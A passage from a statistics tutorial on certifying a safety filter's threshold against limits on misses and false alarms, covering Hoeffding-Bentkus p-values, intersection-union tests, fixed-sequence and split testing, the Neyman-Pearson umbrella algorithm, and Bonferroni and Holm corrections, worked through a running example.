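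Hoeffding's inequality does so badly here because it allows for the largest possible variance of a loss between 0 and 1, which is 0.25. At a 5% miss rate, the variance is only 0.0475, about a fifth of that. The inequality works much better for limits near 50%, but safety filters rarely have such limits.

The Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value, which Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend for bounded losses, adapts to small limits. It takes the smaller of two bounds:

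$$p^{\text{HB}} = \min\Big\{ e^{-n\,h(\min(\hat r,\alpha),\,\alpha)},\;\; e \cdot P\big(\text{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le \lceil n\hat r\rceil\big)\Big\},$$

$$h(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The function $h$ is the relative entropy, which measures how unlikely a coin with bias $b$ is to produce a share $a$ of heads. The bound containing $h$ is a sharper version of Hoeffding's. The other bound, due to Bentkus, is the exact binomial probability with the total loss rounded up to a whole number, multiplied by $e \approx 2.718$. The factor of $e$ makes the bound valid for fractional losses.

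Using the smaller of the two p-values is safe here, although taking the smaller of two p-values normally makes false certificates more likely. Both expressions are upper bounds on the same probability, the chance of an average loss as low as the one observed, so the smaller one is also an upper bound on it.

The three p-values for the miss limit in the running example compare as follows:

| Misses (of 400) | Exact binomial | Hoeffding-Bentkus | Hoeffding |
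|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.61 |
| 11 | 0.019 | 0.052 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.036 | 0.097 | 0.73 |
| 13 | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.78 |

Hoeffding-Bentkus allows at most 10 misses, as does each of its two bounds alone. The threshold 0.5 has 11 misses, so it just fails Hoeffding-Bentkus, though it passes the exact test comfortably. Hoeffding-Bentkus also allows at most 26 false alarms, three fewer than the exact test. When whole errors are counted, neither bound can be smaller than the exact p-value, so Hoeffding-Bentkus has no advantage over the exact test.

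Farzaneh and Simeone also describe p-values based on Bernstein's inequality, which use the variance of the loss and can help when most losses are close to their average. When the variance is unknown, one option they offer is to plug in the worst case of 0.25. This gives a larger p-value than Hoeffding's inequality whenever $\Delta = (\alpha - \hat r)_+$ is positive, because the exponent becomes $n\Delta^2/(0.5 + 0.67\Delta)$, which is smaller than Hoeffding's $2n\Delta^2$. It is therefore not a refinement of Hoeffding, as they present it. The other option is to estimate the variance from the data, which needs an inequality that allows for the error in the estimate.

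The miss rate can be turned into an average over all examples by giving every harmless example a score of $\alpha$. Those scores are fractions, so the exact binomial test no longer applies. With 11 misses, the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value for this average is about 0.58, compared with 0.019 for the exact test on the harmful examples alone. Even with no misses, the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value would be about 0.09, so the operator could not certify any threshold this way.

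### One p-value for two limits

The operator now has a p-value of 0.019 for the miss limit and 0.004 for the false-alarm limit, and needs a single decision. The null hypothesis for the threshold is that it breaks at least one limit. The combined p-value is the larger of the two:

$$p = \max(p_{\text{miss}},\, p_{\text{fa}}).$$

The larger of the two p-values is 0.019, which is below 0.05, so the operator certifies the threshold 0.5. This is the same as running each test at the full 5% level and certifying only if both pass.

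People who have learned to divide the error level by the number of tests may expect each test to need a level of 2.5%. The following proof shows why it doesn't. Suppose the threshold breaks the miss limit. The combined p-value is at most $u$ only if both p-values are, so in particular $p_{\text{miss}}$ has to be at most $u$. Because the threshold breaks the miss limit, that happens with probability at most $u$. If the threshold breaks the false-alarm limit instead, the same argument works with $p_{\text{fa}}$. If it breaks both, either argument will do. In every case

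$$P(p \le u) \le u.$$

The proof doesn't assume that the tests are independent, so it also covers limits tested on overlapping examples, such as a false-alarm limit for all users and another for medical staff. It works for any number of limits.

Correction is necessary when extra tests give extra chances to succeed by luck. According to *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), a company that launches a product change when any one of $M$ metrics improves has to run each test at level $\alpha/M$, as in the Bonferroni correction, but needs no adjustment if it launches only when every metric passes a test that it has not become unacceptably worse. A second limit on the same threshold likewise adds a requirement, so it needs no correction. Testing a second candidate threshold does need correction, because it adds a chance to succeed.

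Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, because the null hypothesis is a union (one limit or the other is broken) and the claim the operator wants to establish is an intersection (both limits hold). The usual source is Berger's 1980 report *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, which appeared in *Technometrics* in 1982. *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem* (Saikali and Berger, 1998) also credits a 1973 work by Gleser. Berger was interested in buyers who inspect goods, and the report's example is upholstery fabric that had to meet nine standards for strength, colourfastness, flammability and so on. Berger called the test very simple but could not find it described in the literature on testing or quality control.

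### What the second limit costs

Berger distinguishes the consumer's risk of accepting a bad product from the producer's risk of having a good one turned down. Adding the second limit leaves the consumer's risk at 5% but raises the producer's risk, because a good threshold has to pass two tests.

Suppose a threshold has a true miss rate of 2% and a true false-alarm rate of 1%. It makes 12 or fewer misses among 400 harmful examples with probability 93.8%, and 29 or fewer false alarms among 2,000 harmless ones with probability 97.9%. The two counts are independent because they come from different examples, so the operator certifies the threshold with probability $0.938 \times 0.979$, or 91.8%. Testing the miss limit alone would give 93.8%, so adding the false-alarm limit lowers the probability of certification by two percentage points.

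The cost is larger when the true rates are closer to the limits:

| True miss rate | True false-alarm rate | Passes miss test | Passes false-alarm test | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 93.8% | 97.9% | 91.8% |
| 2.75% | 1.2% | 69.0% | 86.9% | 60.0% |
| 5% | 2% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 0.15% |

The middle row uses the rates the operator observed at threshold 0.5. If those were the true rates, the threshold would meet both limits by some margin, yet the operator would still fail to certify it on 40% of calibration sets. The threshold passed in the running example, but it could easily have failed on another set of 2,400 prompts.

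A poor choice of p-value can reduce the chance of certification more than adding the second limit does. With the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value, which allows 10 misses and 26 false alarms, the chance of certifying the threshold in the top row falls from 91.8% to 75.5%.

Each additional limit further lowers the chance of meeting them all. A fabric with a 95% chance of passing each of nine independent tests has only a 63% chance of passing all nine. An operator who adds separate limits for medical staff, lawyers and other groups can expect a similar drop.

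The table also shows that, at true rates of 2% and 1%, the miss test fails about three times as often as the false-alarm test. Even unlimited harmless examples could raise the chance of certification only from 91.8% to 93.8%, so the operator needs more harmful examples to raise it further.

The combined test is very strict for the threshold in the bottom row, where both rates are exactly at their limits. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), which deals with trials that measure several outcomes, notes that if both null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, the chance of passing both is $\alpha^2$. With $\alpha$ at 5%, that is 0.25%. The figure in the table is lower because counts are whole numbers, which makes each test's chance of passing slightly less than 5%.

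Raising the level of each test would break the guarantee for a safety filter, although *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions it as a remedy for low power. Suppose the operator ran each test at 10%, which allows 14 misses. A filter with a miss rate just above 5% and almost no false alarms would easily pass the false-alarm test, and it would pass the miss test 9.9% of the time. The operator would then certify this bad filter almost twice as often as the 5% level permits. Berger proves that the worst case in general is narrowly failing one standard while easily meeting all the others.

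The same bad filter shows that no sensible rule can allow more errors than the combined test. A rule is sensible if a filter never loses its certificate by making fewer errors. If such a rule certified a filter with 13 misses and some number of false alarms, it would also have to certify any filter with 13 or fewer misses and no false alarms. A filter that never raises a false alarm and has a miss rate just above 5% gets such a result 6.1% of the time, so the rule would certify a bad filter more often than the permitted 5% of the time. The same reasoning rules out certifying a filter with 30 false alarms. Berger cites a general theorem of this kind, which Lehmann proved in 1952.

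Rules that aren't sensible in this sense can have more power. Saikali and Berger construct one for two independent p-values. It certifies when both are at most 5%, or when both fall in the same higher band, such as 5% to 10% or 20% to 25%, up to 50%. If one of the classifier's true rates is exactly at its limit, its p-value falls in the same band as the other with probability about 5%, so the chance of wrongly certifying stays under control. Their proof requires continuous p-values, but p-values computed from error counts are discrete.

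Even with a correction for that, an operator would have trouble defending the results. In the running example, 16 misses and 35 false alarms give p-values of 0.21 and 0.24, which fall in the same band, so the filter would get its certificate. If the filter then improved to 12 misses with the same 35 false alarms, the p-values would be 0.036 and 0.24, and it would lose the certificate.

### Two confidence bounds instead of one certificate

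Instead of a certificate, the operator could publish an upper confidence bound for each error rate. The Clopper-Pearson bound (1934) is the highest rate that the exact test does not rule out, which is the rate at which the p-value equals the chosen significance level. At 95% confidence, 11 misses in 400 give an upper bound of 4.5% on the miss rate, and 24 false alarms in 2,000 give 1.7% on the false-alarm rate.

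Each bound can be too low for at most 5% of calibration sets, even when the threshold is good, but a reader who sees both bounds will assume both are true. If the two counts are independent, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach $1 - 0.95^2$, or about 9.8%. To keep this chance at 5%, the operator has to split the 5% evenly between the bounds and compute each at the 97.5% level, which raises them to 4.9% and 1.8%.

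Berger draws the same contrast between the combined test and simultaneous confidence intervals, which need a smaller error rate for each parameter because each interval is a separate statement that may be false. The certificate states only that both limits hold, so it is false only if the threshold breaks at least one of them. In that case, the test for the broken limit already keeps the chance of a false certificate to at most 5%.

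If the operator certifies only when both 97.5% bounds are within the limits, the permitted counts fall to 11 misses and 27 false alarms. The running example still passes, but one more miss would put its miss-rate bound above 5%. For the threshold with a true miss rate of 2% and a true false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance of certification drops from 91.8% to 84.4%. When those rates are 2.75% and 1.2%, it drops from 60.0% to 44.5%.

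In return, the operator gets bounds that do not depend on the limits, so they remain valid if someone changes a limit after seeing the data. If a customer later asks whether the false-alarm rate is under 1.9%, the operator can use the existing bound of 1.8% to certify that it is. The combined test, by contrast, certifies only the limits that the operator fixed beforehand.

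## Searching for a threshold with fixed-sequence testing

The operator in the running example could test the threshold 0.5 at the full 5% level because they had chosen it beforehand using other data. More often, the operator has a list of candidates and wants to use the calibration set to choose among them. Testing all nine thresholds at 5% each would give the bad ones several chances to pass by luck. Fixed-sequence testing uses the full 5% level for every test, but the operator has to fix the order in advance and stop at the first failure.

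### The procedure and its proof

Angelopoulos and colleagues took fixed-sequence testing from the statistics of clinical trials and offer it as one of the rules for the last step of Learn-then-Test. It works as follows:

1. Before looking at the calibration data, put the candidate thresholds in order, with the most promising first.
2. Compute the p-value of the first threshold. If it is at most $\delta$, certify the threshold and go on to the next one, again at the full level $\delta$.
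3. Stop at the first p-value above $\delta$. Later thresholds stay uncertified, however small their p-values are.

The proof looks at only one threshold. Let $t^*$ be the first threshold in the order that breaks a limit, or in the language of testing, the first true null hypothesis. The operator doesn't know which threshold this is, but the population and the order determine it before anyone draws the calibration set. Every other bad threshold comes later, and a failure at $t^*$ ends the testing. The procedure can therefore certify a bad threshold only if it certifies $t^*$, so

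$$P(\text{some bad threshold is certified}) \le P(p_{t^*} \le \delta) \le \delta.$$

If no candidate breaks a limit, a false certificate is impossible. The proof doesn't use the number of candidates, because the procedure reaches later bad thresholds only after wrongly certifying $t^*$.

Suppose the operator cares only about misses and tests upward from 0.1. The thresholds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have p-values below 0.001, 0.4 has 0.004 and 0.5 has 0.019, so all five pass. The p-value at 0.6 is 0.29, so testing stops there. Each test would still use the full 5% level if the list had 900 thresholds. Under the Bonferroni correction, 0.5 would fail even with only nine thresholds in the list.

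The guarantee depends on fixing the order in advance and stopping at the first failure. If the operator sorted the thresholds by their calibration p-values, smallest first, the procedure would certify every threshold with a p-value of at most 5%, which is the same as testing them all with no correction. If testing continued after a failure, each later bad threshold would have its own chance of passing.

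The guarantee holds even if the candidates are tested in a bad order, but the procedure can become useless. Farzaneh and Simeone warn that an unreliable candidate near the front may stop the procedure before it reaches good ones. For a limit on misses alone, it is natural to test thresholds from lowest to highest, because the lowest threshold has the lowest miss rate.

Raising the threshold never reduces the number of misses, so the miss p-values never fall along this order. The operator can therefore skip the step-by-step testing and get the same answer by taking the highest threshold whose p-value is at most $\delta$. *HyPAC* (2026), a method for dividing annotation work between language models and people, uses monotonicity in a similar way to avoid a correction over a grid of threshold pairs, but the argument is weaker for pairs. With a single threshold, all the bad candidates fail if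 the lowest one does. With pairs, there can be many bad candidates, each higher than its neighbour in one threshold and lower in the other. One of these failing doesn't force the others to fail, so several can get separate chances to pass by luck.

### Several starting points

Sometimes the operator expects the good thresholds to lie together but doesn't know where. For this case, Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points, also chosen in advance. With $L$ starting points, the operator runs a separate sequence forward through the order from each one, testing at level $\delta/L$. The first bad threshold in each sequence passes with probability at most $\delta/L$, so the probability that this happens in at least one of the $L$ sequences is at most the sum, $\delta$.

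They suggest a coarse, evenly spaced set of perhaps 20 starting points. Starting at every candidate gives the Bonferroni correction. In one of their image-labelling experiments, with 4,000 calibration images, the single-start and multi-start versions gave label sets of the same size at every reported percentile except the 99.9th, where the sizes were 26 and 25 respectively.

They also simulated an error rate that was below its limit only in the middle of the range, with 1,000 candidates, 5,000 examples and $\delta$ at 10%. At a limit of 15%, fixed-sequence testing certified candidates up to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Bonferroni certified none. Neither method certified any candidates at a limit of 10%, and both certified candidates up to 0.56 at a limit of 20%. The sequence must have started inside the range, because the error rate was above the limit at both ends.

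### Why starting at either end fails with two limits

With limits on both error rates, the operator tests each threshold with the larger of its two p-values. In the running example these are:

| Threshold | Miss p-value | False-alarm p-value | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | below 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | below 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
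| 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | below 0.001 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | below 0.001 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | below 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | below 0.001 | 1.00 |

The combined p-value is high at both ends of the threshold range and low in the middle. A sequence that starts at a threshold of 0.1 fails its first test because the filter flags 15.5% of the harmless prompts, and one that starts at 0.9 fails its first test because the filter misses 22.5% of the harmful ones. Neither sequence certifies any threshold, even though 0.5 would pass if tested at the full level.

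A larger calibration set doesn't help, because it only gives stronger evidence that the thresholds at the ends are bad. The problem is also easy to overlook in a simulation that counts false certificates, since a procedure that never certifies anything issues no false certificates.

Extra starting points help only if one of them is at a threshold that passes. Here, both neighbours of 0.5 fail, so the operator would have to start at 0.5 to certify it. That threshold passes with two starting points, when each test runs at 2.5%, but fails with three, when the level falls to 1.67%.

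Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, met a similar problem with only one limit. They wanted to silence false alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, while keeping the share of genuine alarms among the silenced ones below 5%. Higher thresholds silenced more alarms. They found that testing them from lowest to highest would stop at the first step in 15 of 18 runs, because the lowest threshold silenced no alarms. That left no evidence about the error rate, so its upper confidence bound was 100%. They instead tested the whole grid of thresholds with a Bonferroni correction.

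Their sequence stopped at the first threshold for lack of data, because the number of silenced alarms depends on the threshold. The miss rate doesn't have this problem, since the operator measures it on the same 400 harmful prompts at every threshold. A limit on the share of flags that are correct would have the same problem at the highest thresholds, where the filter flags almost nothing.

### Learning the order on separate data

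One remedy is to start testing in the middle, using separate data to find where the middle is. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this *split fixed-sequence testing*. The operator randomly divides the calibration set in two, uses one part to choose the order of the tests, and computes the p-values on the other. The proof still applies because the order doesn't depend on the data used to compute the p-values.

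Their method for ordering the settings works with any number of limits. On the ordering part of the data, the operator computes a separate p-value for each limit at each setting. Then, for each value of $\beta$ from 0 to 1 in small steps, the operator picks the setting with the smallest maximum gap between its p-values and $\beta$. These picks, with repeats removed, form the sequence. It starts with settings whose p-values are all near zero, which look safest on every limit, and moves towards settings that look worse on all limits at about the same rate.

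To find a single threshold, a simpler rule is to start with the one that has the smallest combined p-value on the ordering part and work outward. If 0.5 comes first, the operator certifies it at the full 5% level, but if 0.4 or 0.6 comes first, that test fails and 0.5 is never tested. A larger ordering part makes the right first pick more likely but leaves fewer examples for testing. With 30% of the running example's prompts used for ordering, 280 harmful ones remain, and the test allows at most 7 misses.

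MAPIE, an open-source Python library for uncertainty estimation, includes this method. Its example *Split Fixed Sequence Testing for Precision Control under Multiple Testing* applies the method to artificial data, requiring at least 80% of flags to be correct, at 90% confidence. The example uses 150 of 500 calibration points to order 100 thresholds and the other 350 to test them. The method certified 38 thresholds, while Bonferroni certified 50 using all 500 points. But the method's lowest certified threshold was 0.356, compared with 0.495 for Bonferroni, so its filter catches more. The number of certified thresholds doesn't matter for that purpose, because the user deploys only one. The example used a single split of one artificial dataset, so it doesn't show how often the method outperforms Bonferroni.

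Fixed-sequence testing gives a valid guarantee for any order fixed in advance, whatever the shape of the error rate. MAPIE states that ordinary fixed-sequence testing can't be applied directly here because the share of correct flags can rise or fall with the threshold, which is too strong. However, testing the thresholds in their natural order can stop too early.

Learning the order from the classifier's training data leaves the whole calibration set for testing. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, tried this with classifiers that have two thresholds and leave inputs that score between them undecided. In a simulation with a very simple score, this approach left 42.6% of inputs undecided, nearly as few as the 42.2% left by their own method, which needs no order.

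The procedure certified nothing when Rava and Gang predicted credit-card defaults with a random forest and boosted trees. They divided the data at random 1,000 times, and the first candidate in the sequence failed every time at every limit they plotted, from 15% to 30%. They explain that flexible models can have misleadingly low errors on their own training data, so the sequence starts with candidates that can't pass on fresh data. The ordering should therefore use examples the classifier hasn't seen in training.

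### Scanning for misses, then testing false alarms once

The other remedy needs no learned order. It uses the fact that the miss rate can only rise with the threshold and the false-alarm rate can only fall. Each limit taken alone then has a natural order that starts from a safe end, and the operator can treat the limits separately:

1. Before looking at the data, choose a level $\delta_1$ for misses and a level $\delta_0$ for false alarms.
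2. Using only the harmful examples, scan upward from the lowest threshold while the miss p-value is at most $\delta_1$. Call the highest threshold that passes $\hat t$. If even the lowest fails, return an empty result.
3. Using only the harmless examples, compute the false-alarm p-value at $\hat t$. Certify $\hat t$ if it is at most $\delta_0$, and otherwise return an empty result.

The guarantee follows from applying the fixed-sequence proof once in each direction. Let $t_{\text{m}}$ be the lowest candidate threshold whose miss rate exceeds the miss limit, and $t_{\text{f}}$ the highest candidate threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds the false-alarm limit. The population determines both, so neither depends on the calibration set.

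Suppose the procedure certifies a threshold that breaks the miss limit. That threshold is at or above $t_{\text{m}}$ and passed its miss test. The filter makes no more misses at $t_{\text{m}}$ than at the certified threshold, so $t_{\text{m}}$ passes too. The probability that $t_{\text{m}}$ passes is at most $\delta_1$.

Now suppose the certified threshold breaks the false-alarm limit. It is then at or below $t_{\text{f}}$. The filter raises no more false alarms at $t_{\text{f}}$ than at the certified threshold, so $t_{\text{f}}$ passes the false-alarm test, which happens with probability at most $\delta_0$. (If no candidate breaks one of the limits, the corresponding mistake can't occur.) A false certificate requires at least one of these two events, so

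$$P(\text{false certificate}) \le \delta_1 + \delta_0.$$

The operator can therefore choose any two levels that add up to at most $\delta$. This holds even if the harmful and harmless samples depend on each other, for instance because some accounts contributed to both, as long as the examples within each sample are independent.

If the two samples are also independent of each other, so are the two events, and the bound improves slightly:

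$$P(\text{false certificate}) \le 1 - (1-\delta_1)(1-\delta_0).$$

With $\delta$ at 5%, this lets the operator use $1-\sqrt{0.95}$, or about 2.53%, for each test instead of 2.5%. The gain is tiny, and in the running example it doesn't change the number of errors either test allows. Rava and Gang use the same product form and the same default split for their own procedure.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a related method for a filter with two thresholds. It runs a fixed sequence of tests at level $\delta/2$ to find the first threshold, then runs a second sequence to find a value for the other threshold at which both limits hold.

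### Running the scan on the example

At a 2.5% significance level for each test, the exact binomial test allows 11 misses among the 400 harmful prompts and 27 false alarms among the 2,000 harmless ones. The scan passes the thresholds 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, with 11 misses at 0.5. It stops at 0.6, which has 17. The operator then tests only 0.5 on the harmless prompts. The filter flags 24 of them, which is within the allowance, so the operator certifies 0.5.

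For one fixed threshold, the combined test could use the full 5% for both limits. Here the procedure searches among several thresholds, so the operator has to split the 5%.

A list of two thresholds shows why. Suppose the lower one never misses anything but has a false-alarm rate just over 2%, while the higher one never raises a false alarm but has a miss rate just over 5%. Both are bad because each exceeds one of the two limits. If the operator ran each test at the 5% level, the higher one would pass its miss test 3.6% of the time, and the procedure would certify it. Otherwise the scan would return the lower one, which would pass its false-alarm test 4.2% of the time. Altogether, the procedure would issue a false certificate for about 7.6% of calibration sets, more than the permitted 5%.

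The split need not be even. The number of errors each test allows depends only on the sample sizes, the limits and the levels, so the operator can compare different splits before seeing any scores. The last column gives the chance that a threshold with a true miss rate of 2% and a true false-alarm rate of 1% passes both tests:

| Level for misses | Level for false alarms | Misses allowed | False alarms allowed | Result in the example | Chance of passing both |
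|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 10 | 28 | empty | 79.0% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 11 | 27 | 0.5 | 84.4% |
| 3.6% | 1.4% | 12 | 26 | 0.5 | 86.6% |
| 4% | 1% | 12 | 25 | 0.5 | 83.4% |

Giving more of the 5% to the miss test helps here because harmful examples are scarcer. The best split in the table gives the miss test just enough to allow a twelfth miss. Raising its level to 4% doesn't allow a thirteenth, and it reduces the number of allowed false alarms by one. The operator has to choose a split before running the tests, since trying several and keeping one that works would be another uncorrected search.

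### When the last test fails

The procedure runs the false-alarm test only once, at $\hat t$. If $\hat t$ fails, no other candidate threshold could have passed both tests at the same two levels. Every candidate above $\hat t$ has too many misses, because the scan stopped just above $\hat t$ and misses can only increase from there. Every candidate below $\hat t$ raises at least as many false alarms as $\hat t$, so it also fails the false-alarm test.

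In the first row of the table, for example, the limit is 10 misses and the scan stops at a threshold of 0.4. The filter raises 38 false alarms there, more than the 28 allowed. At 0.5 it raises only 24, but it makes 11 misses. Thresholds below 0.4 each raise at least 70 false alarms.

So if any candidate passes both tests, the scan finds one. If it finds none, some threshold may still meet both limits. In this example, another split would have certified 0.5.

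The guarantee covers every threshold that passes the miss test at $\delta_1$ and the false-alarm test at $\delta_0$, because the proof doesn't depend on $\hat t$ being the highest. When several thresholds pass both tests, the scan returns the one with the fewest false alarms, but an operator more worried about misses can choose the lowest one, or any in between, after seeing the results. Only 0.5 qualifies among the nine thresholds in the example, but on a finer grid some thresholds just below it might qualify too.

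The scan requires each error rate to move in only one direction as the setting changes, which is always true for one threshold on one score. Split fixed-sequence testing doesn't require this, so it also works for filters with several settings and for limits on quantities such as the share of correct flags. For a single threshold with limits on misses and false alarms, the scan is usually the better choice because it uses every example for testing and can't fail from a bad guess about where to start.

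### The Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm

The first half of the scan is very close to an older method, *Neyman-Pearson classification*, which aims to keep one type of error below a limit while making the other as rare as possible. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) gave a way to do this with any classifier that produces a score. They call it an umbrella algorithm because it covers so many kinds of classifier.

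The algorithm sorts the scores of held-out examples from the class whose errors matter most, which for a safety filter is the harmful inputs, and places the threshold at one of those scores. If the threshold is at the $(m+1)$-th lowest of $n$ harmful scores, the filter misses $m$ of them (assuming no ties). (Tong and colleagues count from the other end of the list, but the result is the same.) The chance that the filter's true miss rate is above the limit is at most the exact binomial p-value for $m$ misses. The algorithm uses the largest $m$ for which this p-value is at most the accepted failure probability, so it allows the same number of misses as the upward scan.

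The umbrella algorithm doesn't need a list of candidates, because the harmful scores provide them. The counting argument used to calculate naive tuning's 55% chance of breaking its limit also shows that choosing the threshold from these scores in this way is safe. With 400 harmful prompts and a level of 2.5%, $m$ is 11, so the threshold goes at the 12th-lowest harmful score. In the running example, 11 harmful prompts score below 0.5 and 17 score below 0.6, so this threshold is at least 0.5 and below 0.6. The filter raises at most 24 false alarms there, so the threshold would also pass the false-alarm test, possibly with fewer false alarms than at 0.5.

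Tong and colleagues compared their umbrella algorithm with naive tuning on 1,000 simulated datasets, with the error limit set at 5%. About half of the naively chosen thresholds had an error above the limit. Choosing the threshold by five-fold cross-validation did no better. Averaging the observed error over five parts of the data removes some noise, but the chosen threshold still has an observed error right at the limit, with no safety margin. The umbrella algorithm kept the error under the limit at least 95% of the time.

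At a 2.5% significance level per test, even a filter that makes no errors needs at least 72 harmful examples to pass the scan at the 5% miss limit and at least 183 harmless examples to pass the final test at the 2% false-alarm limit.

Such a minimum can be a serious obstacle when one class is rare. Tong and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded one. Half of the 60 were used to train the classifier. With the remaining 30, no threshold can guarantee a miss rate below about 7.4% at 90% confidence. They suggested a miss-rate limit of 20% for political scientists willing to accept a false-alarm rate of up to 40%.

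The umbrella algorithm doesn't limit the second error rate, which can be far too high. Rava and Gang simulated two overlapping classes, with a 10% target for each error rate. At the two smallest separations they show, the umbrella algorithm's second error rate was above 10% in all 5,000 repetitions. At the larger of these separations, a threshold with an error rate of exactly 10% on one class has an error rate of about 24% on the other, so no threshold could have met both targets. A scan followed by a false-alarm test would almost always have returned no threshold.

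## How much the multiple-testing correction costs

An operator who fixes one threshold in advance can certify it with up to 12 misses among the running example's 400 harmful prompts. If the operator instead searches a list of candidate thresholds and applies the simplest correction for multiple testing, the limit falls to 9 misses with nine candidates and 4 misses with 1,000 candidates. Other methods lower the limit less, but each needs extra structure or extra data.

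### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction tests each of the $N$ candidates at level $\delta/N$ and certifies every one that passes. Each bad candidate passes with probability at most $\delta/N$, and there are at most $N$ of them. By the union bound, the chance that at least one bad candidate passes is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is at most $\delta$. The correction doesn't require a testing order or any assumption about how the tests depend on each other. Adding a second limit doesn't increase the number of tests to correct for, because each candidate's combined p-value already covers both limits.

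Bonferroni divides $\delta$ = 5% equally among the nine thresholds, so each test runs at 0.56%. The smallest combined p-value in the running example is 0.019, at the threshold 0.5, so Bonferroni certifies nothing. It allows at most 24 false alarms and 9 misses here. At 0.5 the filter raises 24 false alarms but makes 11 misses. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 reduces the misses to 9 but increases the false alarms to 38. An upward scan followed by one false-alarm test certifies 0.5 on the same data.

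Holm's method (1979) sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It tests the smallest at $\delta/N$, the next at $\delta/(N-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first failure. To see why this is safe, suppose $m$ of the candidates are bad. Before the method certifies its first bad candidate, it can have certified at most the $N-m$ good ones, so it tests that bad candidate at a level of at most $\delta/m$. A false certificate therefore requires some bad candidate to have a p-value of at most $\delta/m$, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ by the union bound.

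Holm certifies everything that Bonferroni does and sometimes more. But its first test is the same as Bonferroni's, so it certifies nothing when Bonferroni certifies nothing. In Syed and Yasaei's 432 comparisons on intensive-care alarms, switching from Bonferroni to Holm never changed whether anything could be certified, and it raised the average share of false alarms silenced by at most 0.87 percentage points.

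*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) reports a larger gain for Holm in product experiments, about 4.5 points. A product team may care about every metric that passes, but a filter's operator deploys only one setting, so extra certificates help only if one of them is for a better setting.

The operator can also divide the 5% unevenly, since the union bound only requires the levels to add up to $\delta$. If the operator had expected the threshold 0.5 to do well and had given it 2.5%, leaving 0.31% for each of the other eight, 0.5 would have passed. The allowance for the other thresholds would have fallen only from 9 misses and 24 false alarms to 8 and 23, so a wrong guess would have done little harm. The operator has to choose the levels before seeing any scores.

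### The penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates

If the filter catches all $n$ harmful examples, its p-value for the miss limit is $(1-\alpha)^n$. Bonferroni certifies it when this is at most $\delta/N$, which gives

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta) + \ln N}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate thresholds. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, certifying one threshold takes 59 harmful examples with no misses. Nine thresholds take 102, a hundred take 149 and a thousand take 194, so each tenfold increase adds about 45 examples. Even a million thresholds take only 328. For the 2% limit on false alarms, the number of harmless examples required rises from 149 for one threshold to 491 for a thousand.

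The search requires more harmful examples when the filter misses some inputs, as real filters do. If the filter misses a share $\hat r$ of the calibration examples, the denominator becomes roughly $h(\hat r, \alpha)$, the relative entropy in the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value. This falls from 0.0513 with no misses to 0.0063 at a miss rate of 2.75%, so each tenfold increase in candidates requires about 350 additional harmful examples instead of 45. At the same miss rate, the operator would need about 580 harmful prompts instead of 400 to certify 0.5 with Bonferroni over nine thresholds.

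With the calibration set fixed at 400 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, the price shows up as a smaller allowance. The last column gives the chance of certifying a threshold whose true miss rate is 2% and whose true false-alarm rate is 1%:

| Candidates | Level of each test | Misses allowed (of 400) | False alarms allowed (of 2,000) | Chance of certifying the 2% / 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
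| 1 | 5% | 12 | 29 | 91.8% |
| 9 | 0.56% | 9 | 24 | 60.6% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 6 | 20 | 17.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 4 | 17 | 2.9% |

So even though the amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of candidates, an operator who can't collect more can face a steep drop in the chance of certifying a good threshold. The threshold in the last column is well inside both limits, yet Bonferroni over 1,000 candidates would almost never certify it on a calibration set of this size. A long list may include other good thresholds, but those close to this one make nearly the same errors and will usually fail certification too.

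### Why both corrections are too cautious for neighbouring thresholds

The union bound allows for the worst case, in which no two bad candidates pass on the same calibration set, so their chances of passing add up. But a filter with its threshold at 0.50 flags almost the same inputs as one at 0.51, so if one passes by luck, the other probably does too. In the extreme case, an operator could list one threshold nine times, and Bonferroni would divide the level by nine even though the extra entries add no risk. *I-CALM* (2026), which sets thresholds for when a language model should answer or abstain, also notes that Bonferroni can be conservative when neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same items.

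With 1,000 candidates for a single threshold, Bonferroni leaves almost all of the 5% unused. As in the proof for the upward scan, a bad threshold can pass the miss test only if the lowest bad one passes too. Bonferroni tests each candidate at the 0.005% level, so the chance that any bad threshold passes is at most 0.005%, a thousandth of what the operator was willing to accept.

The same holds for false alarms, from the other end. With both limits, the chance of a false certificate is therefore at most twice the level of each test, so the scan can use 2.5% for each limit no matter how many thresholds there are.

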